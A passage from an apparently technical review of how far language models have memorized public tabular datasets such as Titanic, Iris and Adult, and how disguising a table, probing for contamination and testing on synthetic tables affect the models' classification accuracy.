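The rule assumes that a model with no knowledge of the dataset would do no better than chance. The Titanic results give reason to doubt this. Llama-70B scored 0.57 on the real table and 0.54 on the like version, where the passengers are random mixtures of values, so there are no real rows to remember.

A score of 0.54 on the like version is odd in itself, because the hidden value there is unrelated to the rest of the row. If the wrong options were ordinary draws from the same column, the right one would be just another draw, and no method could do better than 20%. The options must therefore contain some clue, most likely that the wrong options have to differ from the right one. About three quarters of the Titanic's passengers traveled without parents or children. When the hidden number is 0, only the right option can contain a 0, and a model that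 picks the most common value will be correct.

Silvestri and colleagues accept that knowing the marginal distributions explains part of the Titanic scores, and they treat this as knowledge of the dataset. It may be, but a model could also guess that most people on a ship aren't traveling with their children.

Comparing the models with the two opponents that use value frequencies is more informative than the registry. Four of the six models significantly beat at least one of these opponents at completion on the real Titanic table, which suggests that they retain more about the table than which values are common. None of the six did so on Adult, although all six count as contaminated. Adult might be in the registry only because the models picked common values.

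The existence probes for Adult support the same conclusion. Qwen-7B picked the unaltered row 46% of the time on the like version and 30% of the time on the real version. If the model were recognizing real people from the census, it should have done better on the real table.

All the models did better at completion on the real Adult dataset than on the like version, so they evidently made some use of the relations between columns. That doesn't require exposure to the file, since anyone would expect a graduate of a professional school to work in a profession. The low scores on the swapped version are no more decisive, because swapping also produces implausible people, and a model with good general knowledge will avoid the answers scored as correct.

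The Iris results are better evidence of contamination. Llama-70B's score fell by more than half on the like version, and it fell to chance when the names were removed, even though the numbers were the same. One of the printed probes hides the sepal length of a setosa, one of the three species, and offers 6.1, 5.1, 5.0, 6.8 and 7.0 centimeters. A model that knows setosa sepals are usually about 5 centimeters long can narrow the choice to two and guess right half the time, which is close to Llama-70B's score of 0.53. Much of the writing about setosa sepals is about this dataset, so even that knowledge is probably partial knowledge of Iris, but it is not evidence that the model remembers individual flowers.

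On Credit, Llama-70B did far better with the names hidden (0.68) than with them visible (0.39). The table lists each client's bills for six consecutive months, which tend to be similar, so a model can look for amounts that fit together without having seen the table. In the first version of their paper, Silvestri and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the high scores with names hidden, but they still count Credit among the contaminated datasets.

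The synthetic control cannot settle any of this, because its columns have no meaning and a model can't apply general knowledge to them. It shows only that the method doesn't flag a model that has no basis for its guesses. A better control would be a new table about a familiar subject, such as census data collected after the models' training. If models beat random guessing on that table too, the rule is detecting plausible guesses. Blood and Mushroom provide some reassurance, since their columns have meaning and no model showed a signal on them.

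### Datasets the probes may have missed

No model showed a signal on Pima Diabetes, but a recitation test suggests that at least one should have. Bordt and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B could reproduce the file's opening rows, and Silvestri's Llama-70B is from the same family, though it may be a different release. These rows are a small part of the file, and a probe about a patient in any other row wouldn't detect that the model had memorized them.

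Knowledge of the subject can also make the probes fail. Llama-70B scored 0.42 on the obfuscated version of Pima Diabetes and 0.18 on the real one, possibly because the file records missing insulin measurements as 0 for many patients. The column name, which the obfuscated version replaces with a code, may lead the model to rule out 0 as an impossible insulin level.

The share of columns that the tester hides also affects the results. When Silvestri and colleagues raised it from a fifth to a half, Mistral-7B showed a completion signal on Iris and Qwen-32B showed one on Blood, neither of which is in the registry, but completion scores on Credit fell to between 0.14 and 0.28. They suggest combining results from several settings. Making the model's answers more random changed few verdicts.

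They state clearly that their method can reveal contamination but can't rule it out. To find out how much it misses, they propose training a model further on tables it has never seen and checking whether the probes detect them. The experiment would also be worth doing to measure false alarms, because it would allow a comparison between two copies of a model that have the same general knowledge and differ only in whether they saw the table.

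### Do the column names matter?

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, drew a stronger conclusion about names than the later version. It reported signals only for datasets with meaningful column names or categories, with scores falling to almost random without them. No model passed the existence probes. Silvestri and colleagues concluded that the models remembered the meaning of a dataset but not its rows.

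The results for Credit did not fit the pattern, as three of the five models tested at the time scored higher on the obfuscated version than on the real one. The comparison between datasets was also weak. The three datasets that showed a signal (Adult, Titanic and Credit) were the best known, and they also had meaningful names, unlike the telescope readings and the synthetic table. Either fame or names could explain the difference.

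The later version adds two datasets, the swapped tables, a larger model and a less strict threshold. It reports existence signals for the larger models and so drops the claim that models remember no rows. Its claim about names is now only that the knowledge depends on them "at least in part", which is a safer reading of the data. Scores on Adult, Titanic and Iris fall sharply when names are removed, but a model that had memorized a dataset might also fail to recognize it in coded form.

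### Withholding a whole class

A probe without column names would avoid much of the trouble with general knowledge. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, from August 2026, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tables with numbers in place of column names, without identifying the datasets. The labeled examples left out one class. With Iris, for instance, the model might see labeled flowers of two species and then have to label flowers of the third.

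All eight conventional methods that Garnelo and Czarnecki tried scored zero, as expected of methods that learn only from the examples. Claude had near-perfect results on Iris and the breast cancer dataset, and it also recovered many of the original labels on Wine and on Banknote, a table of measurements from genuine and forged banknotes. Garnelo and Czarnecki call this direct evidence of memorization and left the four datasets out of their main experiments.

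A model could also pass without recognizing the dataset, by working out the missing label from the prompt and giving it to new rows that look unlike all the examples. According to the prompt, labels are whole numbers starting from 0, so if the examples include only classes 0 and 2, the missing label is probably 1. If every example belongs to class 0, the prompt still reveals the other label because it mentions class 1.

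The datasets that Garnelo and Czarnecki did not flag help to judge this explanation.

| Dataset | Columns | Classes | Flagged as memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 3 | yes |
| Banknote | 4 | 2 | yes |
| Wine | 13 | 3 | yes |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2 | yes |
| Balance Scale | 4 | 3 | no |
| Sonar | 60 | 2 | no |
| Dermatology | 34 | 6 | no |
| Linear (synthetic) | 32 | 2 | no |

Claude did not give the missing label every time. If it had, it would also have done well on Sonar and the linear dataset, which have only two labels. To explain the results without memory, one has to assume that Claude gives the missing label only when the new rows look different enough.

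That remains possible. The flagged datasets all have classes that are fairly easy to tell apart, but in the linear dataset the two classes lie on either side of a boundary and cover almost the same range in every column, so the withheld rows wouldn't look unusual. Claude can't have memorized this table, but the other explanation also predicts failure on it.

The Dermatology result is harder to explain away, because the dataset records the symptoms of six skin diseases that conventional classifiers separate well, and a gap in the labels would often be visible. If Claude were spotting unfamiliar rows, it should have had some success there. However, the table has 34 columns, and the same paper shows that Claude's predictions get worse as columns are added.

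This makes the breast cancer result the best evidence for memory, since Claude labeled the withheld rows almost perfectly even though the dataset has 30 columns. But malignant tumors in that dataset are larger on most measurements, so one column might be enough to show that the new rows are different. For Iris and Banknote, which have four columns each, the probe alone isn't enough to tell which of the two explanations is right. Claude still very likely knows Iris, given how many other models can recite it.

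A model can also succeed without having stored individual rows. If it recognized Iris from its numbers and had learned that the third species has the longest petals, it could label all of the flowers correctly. So "memorized" is too strong a term for what the probe detects, even if Claude did recognize the datasets.

The probe would be more convincing if the labels were arbitrary numbers such as 17, 42 and 85, because a model couldn't work out the missing one from the others. However, the model would then need another way to show that it recognized the class. A simpler change would be to keep the prompt and run it on new data with clearly separate classes. Garnelo and Czarnecki already had suitable data, since some of the synthetic tables they made for other experiments contain three or four clusters of points. If Claude gave the missing label to a withheld cluster in one of these tables,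 it could not be doing so from memory.

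## Classification accuracy when a familiar dataset is disguised

Recitation tests and multiple-choice probes can show that a model has information about a dataset, but they don't measure how much that information raises its score. A tester can measure this by disguising the table, which changes how the data look but keeps the prediction problem the same. A method that learns from the labeled rows should do equally well on both versions. If a model does worse on the disguised version, the drop estimates how much recognizing the original raised its score.

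Bordt and colleagues ran this experiment in 2024 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are now far out of date, so the scores below are historical, but the experiment used finer disguises than the later studies described at the end of this section.

### Four versions of one table

The researchers showed the models each dataset in four formats. Here is the first flower in the Iris file:

| Format | Column names | Values | Label | Description in the prompt |
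|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | sepal_length, sepal_width, petal_length, petal_width | 5.1, 3.5, 1.4, 0.2 | Iris-setosa | "the famous Iris flower data set" |
| Perturbed | same as original | 5.2, 3.4, 1.3, 0.2 | Iris-setosa | same as original |
| Task | Length of Sepal (cm), and so on | 5.21, 3.43, 1.30, 0.19 | Setosa | species of "the Iris flowering plant" |
| Statistical | X1, X2, X3, X4 | 2.65, -2.76, 4.69, 4.33 | 0 | "a classification problem" |

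Each format builds on the one above it, so the changes add up.

For the perturbed format, Bordt and colleagues changed at least one digit in almost every number, aiming for a difference of about 1%, and replaced names and ID numbers with ones that don't occur in the file. In the Titanic dataset, for example, Mrs. Cumings would get a different name, and her fare might change from 71.2833 to 71.9833. The prompt still names the dataset, but the model can no longer match a row exactly.

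The task format removes familiar names and wording. The researchers renamed the columns without changing their meaning ("BMI" became "Body Mass Index"), recoded categories ("United-States" became "USA") and rounded numbers to two decimals. The prompt describes the task but no longer names the dataset. Iris is still easy to recognize, since few other tables list the sepals and petals of iris plants.

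The statistical format removes all meaning and natural scale from the data, so knowing about flowers no longer helps a model classify the Iris dataset. The researchers converted categories to numbers and rescaled every column to have an average of zero and the same spread. In the printed Iris example, the values are also reversed, so shorter sepals have larger numbers.

Every prompt contained 20 labeled rows, chosen at random but with labels in the same proportions as in the whole dataset. To check that the disguises had left the problem intact, Bordt and colleagues also trained logistic regression on all four versions. On the famous datasets, its accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

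### GPT-4 on five famous datasets

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in each format. The last two columns show logistic regression on the original data and the majority-class baseline.

| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical | Logistic regression | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Adult | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
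| Pima Diabetes | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Wine | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Iris | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

The most striking result is on the Titanic dataset, where GPT-4 reached an accuracy of 0.96, compared with 0.79 for logistic regression and 0.80 for an ensemble of decision trees. Survival depended partly on chance, which the passenger data can't account for, so GPT-4 could hardly have scored that high without having memorized what happened to individual passengers. Its accuracy fell to 0.82 when the names and exact values were removed.

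A rough calculation shows how much recall this implies. Suppose that GPT-4 remembers the outcome for a share *r* of the passengers and predicts the rest as well as it does in the perturbed format. Then

*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.82 = 0.96, so *r* = 0.14 / 0.18 ≈ 0.78

GPT-4 would have to recall about 78% of the outcomes, which is plausible given how much of the file it could reproduce from memory. Changing the names may also have removed some legitimate clues, such as the title "Master" for boys, but these are unlikely to account for 14 points.

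The new column names and wording lowered GPT-4's accuracy on Titanic by only another two points. Its 0.80 in the task format is close to the 79% accuracy of predicting from sex alone on the passengers in the file, which requires only world knowledge. In the statistical format, GPT-4 couldn't identify the sex column and scored 0.65, barely above the baseline.

Bordt and colleagues report that disguise cost GPT-4 an average of 6 percentage points on the famous datasets. This is the loss from the original to the task format, and it is very uneven:

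| Dataset | Points lost, original to task |
|---|---|
| Titanic | 16 |
| Wine | 9 |
| Iris | 4 |
| Adult | 2 |
| Pima Diabetes | 1 |
| Average | 6.4 |

Titanic and Wine account for 25 of the 32 points lost. The standard errors are between one and three points, so the losses on Adult and Pima Diabetes could be noise, and the loss on Iris amounts to about six flowers. The average loss is therefore a poor guide to how much contamination would inflate a score on any other dataset.

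The Wine result differs from the Titanic one. GPT-4 lost only one point when the exact values changed, so it probably wasn't recalling individual wines. It lost the other eight when the familiar names and the reference to the dataset were removed. It may have known some things about the dataset, such as the typical measurements of each type of wine, that it could use only when the prompt named the source. But the new names may also have been harder for it to use. Its accuracy was slightly higher (0.90) when the columns had no meaningful names at all, though that difference could be chance.

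Contamination also affects how the model compares with ordinary methods. On the original data, GPT-4 beat logistic regression on Titanic and Iris. (The paper's text reports three wins, but its table shows two.) In the task format, it was ahead only on Titanic, by one point.

### The same disguises on unfamiliar data

A drop in accuracy could have a simpler cause than lost memories, since changes in wording alone can shift a model's score by several points. Bordt and colleagues therefore took the five unfamiliar datasets from their recitation tests, which were either new or not freely available, and put them through the same four formats. Four of them gave these results for GPT-4:

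| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| ICU | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| FICO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| ACS Travel | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Average accuracy was 0.69 in the original format and 0.70 in the task format, but fell to 0.55 in the statistical format, which removed the data's meaning. On the fifth dataset, Spaceship Titanic, accuracy also did not change significantly across the first three formats, but unlike on the other datasets, it did not fall sharply in the statistical format. Bordt and colleagues suggest that this is because the data describe an invented event, in columns with invented names, so there was little world knowledge to lose.

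If the new wording had made the prompts harder in general, GPT-4 should have lost accuracy on these datasets too. Bordt and colleagues conclude that memorization had inflated the scores on the famous datasets.

Most of the drop in the statistical format must instead come from losing world knowledge. The drop occurred on both groups of datasets and was larger on the unfamiliar ones (about 15 points, against 8), which the model could not have memorized. If a tester replaces column names with codes and accuracy collapses, the collapse therefore doesn't show contamination.

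### Weaknesses of the comparison

The argument assumes that the two groups of datasets differ mainly in whether GPT-4 had seen them, but each unfamiliar dataset has some weakness as a control.

| Dataset | Weakness as a control |
|---|---|
| ACS Income | built to resemble Adult |
| ACS Travel | hard to predict, even for logistic regression |
| FICO | GPT-4 could list its columns |
| ICU | only 102 rows, and the source data had been online since 2018 |
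| Spaceship Titanic | this version of GPT-4 knew its columns and their values |

The last entry reflects a problem with the model. To save money, Bordt and colleagues ran the classification experiment on a newer GPT-4 whose training data extended to December 2023, after some of the "novel" data had appeared. They repeated the memorization tests on this version and again found no sign that it could recite the novel tables. An older, more expensive GPT-4 performed about as well in limited checks, which covered only the original format. Contamination of the novel datasets would probably make results on the familiar and novel datasets look more alike, so it can't easily explain why they differ.

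ACS Income resembles Adult, so GPT-4 may have applied what it knew about Adult to the newer table, and its 0.78 accuracy there isn't a pure measure of performance on unfamiliar data. But the resemblance also makes the two tables the best-matched pair in the experiment, and disguising them lowered GPT-4's accuracy by similar amounts, two points on Adult and one on ACS Income. This fits the recitation tests, in which GPT-4 could reproduce only the opening rows of Adult. The experiment provides little evidence that memorization inflated GPT-4's score on Adult, although Bordt and colleagues group that dataset with the memorized ones.

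GPT-4 also started with much higher accuracy on the famous datasets than on the unfamiliar ones, so it had more to lose. This can't be the whole explanation, because its accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets fell by about 15 points when the meaning was removed but did not fall under the milder disguises.

Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that the groups differ in other ways but think those differences are highly unlikely to have produced the results. Their view is convincing for Titanic even without the control group, because methods that use only the passenger data cannot reach an accuracy of 0.96. The case is weaker for Wine, and the losses on the other three datasets are too small to support much of a conclusion.

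### Models that had memorized less

The researchers sent the same prompts to two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B. Comparing all four models helps separate the effect of memorized rows from the other effects of disguise. The table shows how many points each model lost between the original and task formats. The unfamiliar datasets are the four in the table of GPT-4's results above.

| Model | Titanic | Average of the other four famous datasets | Average of the four unfamiliar datasets |
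|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16 | 4.0 | -1.3 (a gain) |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2 | 3.0 | slight loss, not significant |

Bordt and colleagues report that the open models gave similar results overall, with accuracy on the famous datasets falling as the disguise grew heavier. They advise caution because the open models may have trained on some of the "unfamiliar" datasets, and because recitation tests suggested that these models had not memorized any whole table except Iris.

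When the famous datasets other than Titanic were disguised, the models all lost about three or four points of accuracy, even though they differed widely in how much they could recite. Part of this loss may reflect partial knowledge of the data, and part may have nothing to do with memory. Llama lost six points on FICO, although it showed no clear signs of having memorized that table. A three-point loss is therefore weak evidence of contamination, but GPT-4's 16-point loss on Titanic clearly stands out.

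The most surprising result is that GPT-3.5 scored only 0.81 on the original Titanic data, about the same as the open models, even though it had memorized the file. Like the small model that Magar and Schwartz trained, it evidently made little use of the memorized data when asked for the labels.

GPT-3.5 provides a cleaner control because its training data ended in 2021, which avoids the problem with GPT-4's training cutoff. Its accuracy fell by an average of three points on the five famous datasets and did not fall on the four unfamiliar ones, which suggests that familiarity has a small effect.

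### Forecasting before and after the training cutoff

Daily market prices allow a clearer test of recall, because neither world knowledge nor recent prices help much in predicting the next day's price, so a model that does very well must be recalling the answer. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the values of a financial series on 20 consecutive days and asked for the next day's value. For this experiment they used versions of both models whose training data ended in 2021.

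They measured the error as a share of the true value and capped it at 2%, so that a few wild answers couldn't dominate the average. If *y* is the true value and *ŷ* the prediction, the error for one day is

min(|*ŷ* − *y*| / |*y*|, 0.02)

The baseline simply repeats the previous day's value. The table shows GPT-4's average error.

| Series | GPT-4, 2020 | GPT-4, 2022 | Baseline, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
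| US dollar to yuan | 0.13% | 0.32% | 0.24% |
| US dollar to euro | 0.14% | 0.59% | 0.44% |
| NASDAQ | 0.07% | 1.30% | 1.20% |
| MSCI World | 0.30% | 1.03% | 0.92% |
| Netflix | 0.25% | 1.60% | 1.47% |

GPT-4 did worse than the baseline on every series in 2022, although its 2020 results alone would suggest that it could predict the stock market. GPT-3.5's performance declined less between the two years, with its NASDAQ error rising from 0.65% to 1.35%.

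The paper gives the baseline only for 2022, so some of the difference could come from prices moving less in 2020. That can't explain the NASDAQ figure, because 2020 included the market crash at the start of the pandemic. The prompts also named the series and the year, which would have made recall easier.

Later work in finance suggests that such recall is hard to prevent. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a study by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which a model often reproduced economic figures from before its training cutoff almost exactly. Neither masking the data nor telling the model to respect historical boundaries prevented this.

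*MemTrial* (2026), which tests language models as portfolio managers, finds a similar drop after the training cutoff in newer models. Given only a date, every model recalled the returns of different kinds of assets from before its cutoff and hardly any from after it. With the dates hidden, GPT-4.1 mini's portfolios still beat an equal split of the money by 0.13 percentage points a month before the cutoff, but trailed it by 0.10 points afterward. The model may have recognized the period from the numbers, or it may have learned in general which kinds of assets did well in those years.

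### Disguise and new data with later models

It is unclear whether newer models gain as much from familiarity with the Titanic dataset as GPT-4 did. The six open models Silvestri and colleagues tested in 2025 could complete very few of its rows, so they would have trouble recalling individual passengers. But the withheld-class probe in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 still recognized Iris and several other datasets in 2026. Recent studies have approached the question by disguising tables in other ways or testing on newer data.

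*Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (Ding, 2026) analyzes tests that 126 students ran on 18 public datasets with two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and mini. Ding rated how widely each dataset appears in tutorials and repositories. The ratings had almost no correlation with the models' best zero-shot error (-0.13, with a p-value of 0.60). If fame greatly inflated scores, better-known datasets should have had lower errors, but the subjective ratings and differences in dataset difficulty could hide such an effect.

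Ding then disguised six of the datasets. Hiding the column names had weak and inconsistent effects. Replacing each number with its decile, from 0 for the lowest tenth of the column to 9 for the highest, moved the models' performance toward chance wherever it had been better than chance. Logistic regression trained on the same deciles lost at most 0.09 in AUC, so the deciles still contained the information needed for prediction. According to the paper's abstract, the models depend on recognizable column names, but this experiment suggests that they depend on the values.

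Replacing values with deciles reduced the models' accuracy more on famous datasets than on obscure ones. Ding does not treat this as evidence of contamination, because the models had accuracy to lose only on the famous datasets. Deciles also remove the natural scale of the numbers. General knowledge that a glucose level of 180 is high can't be applied as directly to "decile 9", so the experiment can't separate recall from world knowledge. Changing a digit or two, as in the perturbed format, would interfere with recall but leave the scale intact.

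In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) examined how removing column and label names affects a model's performance on data it can't have memorized. They tested four models, the newest of which was Llama 4 Maverick, on six fairly recent datasets without labeled examples. Two of the datasets were released after all four models, and two others consist of synthetic records from 2025 competitions.

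| Dataset | Why recall is unlikely | Average points lost without names |
|---|---|---|
| Students | released July 2025 | 27.5 |
| Paddy | released July 2025 | 3.0 |
| Personality | synthetic, 2025 | 26.6 |
| Loan | synthetic, 2025 | 20.3 |
| Glioma | released 2022, so recall is possible | 39.4 |
| Breast | released 2018, so recall is possible | 4.1 |

Accuracy fell by 20 points on average, and the drop was large on three of the four datasets that the models were least likely to know. This supports the earlier conclusion that a drop after removing names is not a sign of contamination. Qiu and colleagues add that the result doesn't rule out memorization either, because hiding the names removes both meaning and cues for recall.

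The loss is partly an artifact, because when a prompt has no examples and uses labels such as "Class 0" and "Class 1", nothing in it indicates which class is which. On the two-class Glioma dataset, three of the models scored between 33% and 35% without names. Swapping their answers would have given about 66%, so the answers followed some pattern in the data but had the labels reversed. The 20 labeled rows in Bordt and colleagues' prompts avoid this problem.

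*Do You Even Need More Data?* compares 24 well-known datasets with eight published after October 2024. With no labeled examples, GPT-4o mini's AUC was 0.731 on the older datasets and 0.664 on the newer ones, and Qwen3-14B's was 0.699 and 0.657. The researchers conclude that the newer datasets are simply harder, although these drops alone could suggest contamination. They tested TabPFN-3 Plus, a tabular foundation model, which is built for tables instead of text and predicts from labeled rows given as input. Its score with 16 labeled rows was also lower on the newer datasets, even though TabPFN models learn largely from synthetic tables and should have little to recall about real ones.

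This control is valuable because comparing old and new datasets can't otherwise separate familiarity from difficulty. However, the exact result is uncertain because the paper reports TabPFN's drop as about 4 points in one table and about 8 in the text. If the drop was 8 points, the language models lost no more than TabPFN did. If it was 4, GPT-4o mini lost about 2 points more, which could reflect some recall, but a difference that small could also be chance with only eight new datasets.

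*In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) uses the most elaborate recent disguise. The study asked nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families to predict properties of molecules from three public datasets, all dating from before 2018. Each row contains a molecule, written as a string of characters, and a measured or computed value.

Busch and colleagues use six levels of disguise. At the lightest, the prompt names the property, such as solubility. Heavier levels call it only a "molecular property", and the heaviest remove all mention of chemistry and replace the characters in the molecule's string with arbitrary ones. At every second level, the researchers also multiply the target values by -1 and rescale them to 0–100. This makes any memorized value wrong but leaves the relationship between molecule and property as easy to learn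 as before. They convert the predictions back before scoring them so that the levels remain comparable.

They also checked their memorization test on values the models must have seen (atomic masses and boiling points from public sources) and on data the models can't have seen (drug measurements from a 2025 competition). They found no evidence that the models were retrieving exact values from the three older datasets.

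Without any examples, the largest models' solubility predictions had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90 with the measured values. For a dataset of atomization energies, the correlation was near zero for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached about 0.53. Busch and colleagues suggest that solubility, or that particular dataset, was more common in the training text. Scores on the undisguised data can't show whether a model learned how solubility depends on a molecule's structure, which would help with new molecules, or retained approximate values for these particular ones.

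The largest models did worse with 60 labeled molecules in the prompt than with none in about half of the cases, but with 1,000 they did better than with none in eight cases out of nine. Busch and colleagues think the models have difficulty combining prior knowledge with a few examples. If so, disguising a dataset could sometimes improve a score by keeping the model from using prior knowledge that conflicts with the examples. The difference between the original and disguised scores would then understate how much the model had been relying on recall.

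## Learning from examples in the prompt when names and recall cannot help

Removing the column names from a public table removes most of the benefit of world knowledge, but a model may still recognize the numbers, as Claude Opus 4.6 probably did with Iris. To rule out both world knowledge and recall, researchers can generate a new table from random numbers. No training text contains a copy of it, and columns named X1 and X2 have no meaning, so a model that predicts better than chance must be learning in context, from the labeled rows in the prompt.

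### A random rule

Bordt and colleagues generated such tables for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each row, they drew *d* numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with an average of zero. They drew *d* weights in the same way and did not show them to the models. The label is 1 if the weighted sum of the row's numbers is at least zero, and 0 otherwise:

*y* = 1 if *z*₁*x*₁ + *z*₂*x*₂ + … + *z*d*x*d ≥ 0

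Suppose there are two columns, with weights 0.8 and −0.5. A row with values 1.2 and 0.3 has a weighted sum of 0.96 − 0.15 = 0.81, so its label is 1. On average, half the rows get each label, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

The researchers compared the models with logistic regression, which looks for this kind of rule, and with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar row. With two columns and 20 labeled rows, all did about equally well. As the number of columns grew, the language models lost accuracy faster than the other two methods.

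Some decline is unavoidable, because the same 20 rows have to determine more weights. Similarity between rows also becomes less informative as columns are added. With *d* columns, the squared distance between two random rows averages 2*d*, with a standard deviation of √(8*d*). The ratio of the standard deviation to the average is √(2/*d*), which is 100% for two columns and 20% for 50. With many columns, all the labeled rows are about equally far from the new one, so the nearest is not a much better guide than the others.

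With eight columns, GPT-4's accuracy rose steadily as the number of labeled rows grew to 200, where it roughly matched the nearest-neighbor classifier but was still behind logistic regression. GPT-3.5 barely improved. Bordt and colleagues conclude that much of the models' accuracy on unfamiliar real tables comes from world knowledge, which fits the sharp drop they saw after removing names and natural scale from those tables. However, their random rule is harder than many real problems because it spreads the signal over all the columns. In the Titanic dataset, for example, most of the signal is in one column, sex.

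*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested OpenAI's Codex models on rows of 16 random integers, with 16 labeled examples per class. Only the larger models could classify new rows, so a large number of columns may not be a fixed barrier.

Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used only two columns so they could map each model's predictions. Even when a straight line separated the classes, the maps for GPT-4o and several smaller models were ragged, with patches of one label inside the other's region. Reordering the same 32 examples changed the map for Llama 3 8B. Yet that model's test accuracy improved with more examples about as much as conventional methods' did, so a model can have good accuracy even when its predictions are quite erratic.

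### Five possible reasons for failure

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki looked for the property of tables that causes trouble for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. They started with 19 small datasets and dropped the four that their withheld-class probe had flagged, along with four on which no conventional method beat the majority-class baseline. One of the latter four lists the final boards of tic-tac-toe games, which fully determine the label, so the failure of every conventional method suggests a fault in how the data were prepared.

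That left nine public tables and two synthetic ones, with 4 to 60 columns and 150 to 690 rows. Each prompt contained 80% of the rows with labels and 20% without, as CSV text with numbered columns. Claude had to label all the test rows in a single response, without tools. To compare datasets, Garnelo and Czarnecki converted accuracy to a score:

score = (accuracy − majority-class baseline) / (best conventional accuracy − majority-class baseline)

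A score of 0 means performance no better than the baseline, and 1 means performance equal to the best of eight conventional classifiers. Claude averaged 0.42, which corresponds to 64% accuracy.

They then tested five possible causes.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | move one class away from the rest in five steps | improved less than any other method |
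| CSV text obscures the columns | include the right answer as a column | near-perfect at most table widths |
| Long decimals are hard to process | round to 8, 4 or 1 decimal places | no change |
| There are too many rows to label at once | split the test rows into halves or quarters | no improvement (0.42, 0.41 and 0.41) |
| There are too many columns | mix the columns into varying numbers of new ones | worse as the number of columns grew |

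In the second experiment, the label itself was included among the features, in the test rows as well as the labeled ones. Claude only had to notice which column always matched the label and copy it. It did so without losing accuracy even among 60 columns, so it can evidently keep track of columns in a wide CSV file. But this test is easy, because the measurements in Sonar, the 60-column table, are decimals, and a column of 0s and 1s stands out. Copying one column also doesn't require weighing several against each other, as most predictions do.

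Two of the other experiments are less conclusive than Garnelo and Czarnecki's verdict of "rejected" suggests. When they moved the classes completely apart, the conventional methods succeeded and Claude's score reached only about 0.4. However, they separated the classes along the line between the two class averages, which can involve many columns at once, so the difficulty could still lie in combining columns. In the other experiment, they split the test rows into quarters, but this still left about 8 to 35 rows to label per response, and Claude might do better with one row at a time.

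### Adding columns without adding information

Garnelo and Czarnecki varied the number of columns using random projection, which replaces the original columns with new ones, each a randomly weighted sum of all the originals. They made tables with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more new columns, up to the original number. Tables with more new columns keep more of the original information, so a method that learns from the rows should do at least as well on them.

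All eight conventional classifiers did. Claude's score fell by an average of 0.009 per added column, and with 16 or more columns it was no better than the majority-class baseline on most datasets. The correlation between its score and the number of columns was only -0.21, so a linear trend accounts for about 4% of the variation in its scores. The downward trend is clear, but the number of columns is a poor predictor of Claude's score on a particular table.

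In a second, more convincing version of the experiment, Garnelo and Czarnecki expanded 20 synthetic two-column tables to between 4 and 64 columns in the same way. If a row contains 0.5 and -0.2, for example, a new column with weights of 0.7 and 0.1 gets the value 0.35 − 0.02 = 0.33. Almost any two of the new columns are enough to reconstruct the original row, so the rest are redundant. The conventional methods did as well as before or better, while Claude's score dropped quickly.

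Distances between rows can't explain this drop. The expanded rows still lie on a plane, and rows that were close together mostly stay close, which is why nearest-neighbor classifiers were unaffected. Extra columns also make the prompt longer, but that alone is unlikely to be the cause, since shortening the prompts by rounding the numbers didn't help.

In many real tables, a single column is informative on its own. Mixing the columns removes this property, so Claude may cope better with 30 ordinary columns than with 30 random mixtures.

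### Which methods the predictions resemble

To see how Claude makes predictions when it does well, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave it 60 labeled points from each of the 20 two-column tables, which contain patterns such as spirals and checkerboards. Claude then labeled a grid of 400 points. They repeated this ten times, made a map of the most common answer at each point, and compared it with the maps produced by 252 versions of conventional classifiers.

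A Gaussian process matched Claude most closely, agreeing on 91.6% of the grid. This method predicts mainly from nearby examples, whose influence fades smoothly with distance. A nearest-neighbor classifier agreed on 91.0%. Most of the disagreements were near the boundaries between classes. The open model Qwen3-235B also resembled distance-based methods most. The ragged maps that Zhao and colleagues found are compatible with this, because a nearest-neighbor classifier also produces ragged boundaries.

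On the wider benchmark tables, none of the 252 conventional classifiers agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of predictions. Claude was right about 64% of the time, so a perfect classifier would have agreed with it about as often. This means that none of the classifiers reproduces Claude's particular errors.

Garnelo and Czarnecki also checked whether Claude behaves like a conventional classifier that increasingly gives up as columns are added. They replaced each classifier's prediction with the most common label with probability

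σ(*a* × *d* + *b*)

where *d* is the number of columns and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Even with *a* and *b* tuned separately for each classifier, agreement rose by at most 0.64 percentage points.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from randomness in Claude's answers. Taking the most common of ten answers removes much of this randomness on the two-column tables, but each benchmark prediction came from a single response. A useful comparison would be how often two runs of Claude agree.

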